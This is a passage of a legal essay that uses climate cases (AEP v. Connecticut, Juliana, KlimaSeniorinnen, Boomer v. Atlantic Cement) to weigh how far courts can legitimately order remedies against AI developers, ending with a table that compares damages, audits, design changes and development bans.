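Climate litigants have already asked courts to take over a large part of national policy, and judges have given three quite different answers.

#### *AEP*: Congress had already spoken

In *American Electric Power Company, Inc. v. Connecticut*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2011, eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued five power companies that produced a quarter of the carbon dioxide from American electricity generation. They argued that the emissions were a public nuisance under federal common law, a small body of judge-made law on national matters such as pollution that crosses state lines. They wanted a judge to cap each company's emissions and lower the cap every year for at least a decade.

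Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg held that the Clean Air Act had displaced any such common-law claim. Congress had given the decision to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and it didn't matter that the agency had not yet set a limit for power plants. A statute displaces a common-law claim if it "speaks directly" to the question, even if Congress doesn't say that it wants to end the claim.

This shows how easily elected representatives can take an issue back from federal judges. But when they do so by delegating to an agency, plaintiffs can lose their claim without getting a working rule in its place. The EPA had promised a final rule by May 2012 but did not finish the one for existing plants until 2015. The Supreme Court suspended that rule the next year, and it never took effect. In 2022 the Court held that Congress had not authorised the agency's main method.

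Congress has passed no general AI statute that could displace common law in this way. The AI plaintiffs also rely mostly on state law, which is harder for Congress to override by accident. Ginsburg left open whether the states could sue the power companies under state nuisance law. That question returned to the Court in October 2026, when eight justices heard an appeal by Exxon and Suncor against a suit brought by Boulder, Colorado. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* reports that Boulder's suit can continue if the justices split evenly. The National Law Review's *Future of Climate Liability Litigation Up in the Air in Suncor* (2026) reports that the highest courts of Colorado and Hawaii have allowed such suits, while Maryland's highest court and a federal appeals court have rejected them.

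The companies argue that a state harmed by pollution can't apply its own law to emissions from elsewhere, according to the National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* (2026). Boulder replies that it wants compensation for injuries in Colorado and isn't trying to regulate other states. If the companies win, AI developers will probably argue that training a model is a national activity too. Their argument would be weaker than the companies', because courts have long applied a state's tort law to defective products made elsewhere. It would be stronger against an order barring a developer from training a model anywhere.

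#### *Juliana*: a plan for the whole country

In *Juliana v. United States* (9th Cir. 2020), 21 young people sued the federal government for promoting fossil fuels. They claimed a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life and asked the court to order the government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions.

Judge Andrew Hurwitz found the young people's evidence compelling and assumed that they had the right they claimed. But the panel dismissed the case for lack of standing, by two votes to one, because a court could not give them what they wanted. Their own experts said that an effective plan would have to transform the country's energy system. That would require deciding how much to spend on public transport and how quickly to adopt renewable energy, and Hurwitz thought elected officials should make those choices. The young people replied that the government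 could write the plan itself, but a judge would then have to decide whether the plan was good enough and supervise it for decades.

Judge Josephine Staton dissented, writing that the Constitution "does not condone the Nation's willful destruction" and that the plaintiffs should have their trial. Hurwitz answered that any injury from the end of the republic would fall on all citizens equally, so nobody could sue over it. He conceded that a broad order might well "goad the political branches into action", but didn't think this gave a court the power to issue one.

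Someone who fears an AI catastrophe could lose a federal case on the same grounds. Suing a company avoids some of the difficulty, because a court can more easily order OpenAI to stop doing something than order Congress to make a plan. But the eight states' demand that OpenAI ensure its self-improving models are aligned raises the problem that troubled Hurwitz, because a judge would have to decide whether the company's safety plan was good enough.

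Hurwitz's reasoning is least convincing about political failure. He left the young plaintiffs to persuade voters, although several had been too young to vote when they sued and the harm may become permanent before they can win an election. Ely's argument is strongest for people in that position. It supports hearing their case, but it gives a judge no basis for deciding how many power stations to close.

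#### *KlimaSeniorinnen*: parliament answers back

An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government was doing too little to protect them from heatwaves. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights agreed by 16 votes to one. It held that the right to private and family life includes protection from serious harm caused by climate change. Switzerland had violated that right partly because it had not set a carbon budget or otherwise quantified its emissions limits. The judges left the choice of measures to the Swiss authorities.

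The Swiss vote on laws directly, which makes this case an unusually hard test for defenders of courts. In 2021 they narrowly rejected a stricter climate law, and in 2023 they approved a target of net zero emissions by 2050. The women in the association could vote both times, so they were not shut out of politics in Ely's sense. The Court relied more on the position of future generations, who will bear much of the burden and can't take part in today's decisions. It also said that courts can't replace legislatures, but democracy means more than the will of the majority.

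Judge Tim Eicke, the British member of the Court, agreed that the Swiss courts should have given the association a proper hearing, but dissented from the rest of the ruling. He thought his colleagues had moved too fast and created a new right with no basis in the European Convention on Human Rights. He also feared that the ruling might slow climate policy, because governments would be busy defending themselves in court.

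Both chambers of the Swiss parliament passed declarations in June 2024 accusing the Court of judicial activism. They said Switzerland need not take further action because it was already doing enough. The declarations had no legal force, and Switzerland is still bound by the Convention. But the Court cannot make a parliament adopt a carbon budget.

On paper, this was the most counter-majoritarian of the three rulings, because Switzerland can't amend the Convention alone. In practice, it worked more like what Waldron calls weak judicial review, in which judges find that a law violates rights and the legislature decides how to respond. Waldron's main argument is only against strong judicial review. Campaigners may find weak review frustrating, but the Swiss government had to explain its climate policy in public, and elected politicians still made the decision.

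### How the remedy changes the objection

American judges have sometimes limited their own role without a legislature requiring it. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), neighbours sued over dust and vibration from a cement plant near Albany. New York's highest court agreed that the plant was a nuisance. But the plant had cost $45 million and employed more than 300 people, while the neighbours' permanent losses came to $185,000. The court let the plant stay open if the company paid the neighbours for those losses. It said that controlling air pollution was a job for government, not for a lawsuit between a company and a few landowners. Congress passed the Clean Air Act that December.

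A judge in an AI case can order the developer to pay damages or issue an injunction telling it what to do. An injunction takes more of the decision away from elected bodies, but a legislature can change the law on which a continuing injunction depends, whereas it usually can't reopen a final award of damages. In 1852, for example, the Supreme Court ordered a company to raise or remove a bridge over the Ohio River because it blocked steamboats. Congress declared the bridge lawful within months, and the Court later accepted that its order no longer applied.

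The table assumes that the ruling rests on common law or a statute, and not on the constitution.

| Outcome | Whom it binds | How easily elected bodies can reverse it | How much policy it decides | What follows for its legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | The defendant, although rivals may take the hint | Easily for future cases, but usually not for a final award | Little: whether this company should have been more careful | Strong, especially if a jury set the amount |
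| An ordered warning or audit | The defendant | Fairly easily, by changing the law behind the order | Some: what users or the public should know | Strong, because voters and legislators learn more and can still choose another rule |
| An ordered design change | The defendant, and in effect its users in other states | Harder if the product is national, because users elsewhere depend on Congress | A good deal: which users' interests matter more | Reasonable if it corrects a proven violation and the judge hears from affected users |
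| A bar on developing a class of model | The named developers, and in effect everyone who would have used the models | Possible by statute, but nobody can give back the lost time | Most: how fast a technology should advance, and who bears the risk | Weak, unless a statute authorises it or it is short and answers an immediate danger |

Large enough damages can move down the table. An award as large as the $1.4 trillion that Meta theoretically faced would close most companies as surely as a ban would. Viscusi's cigarette "tax" also began as a claim for damages.

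A judge could make a bar on development more legitimate by giving it an end date. Canadian courts often delay the effect of a ruling against a statute to give the legislature time to write a new one. Similarly, a judge who found an immediate danger could halt one kind of training for six months or until a legislature or regulator set a test for it, whichever came first. If legislators did nothing, the order would lapse and the plaintiffs would have to return with fresh evidence, so they would have much less protection than under a permanent ban. But a developer that wanted to resume sooner would have a strong reason to ask the legislature for a rule.
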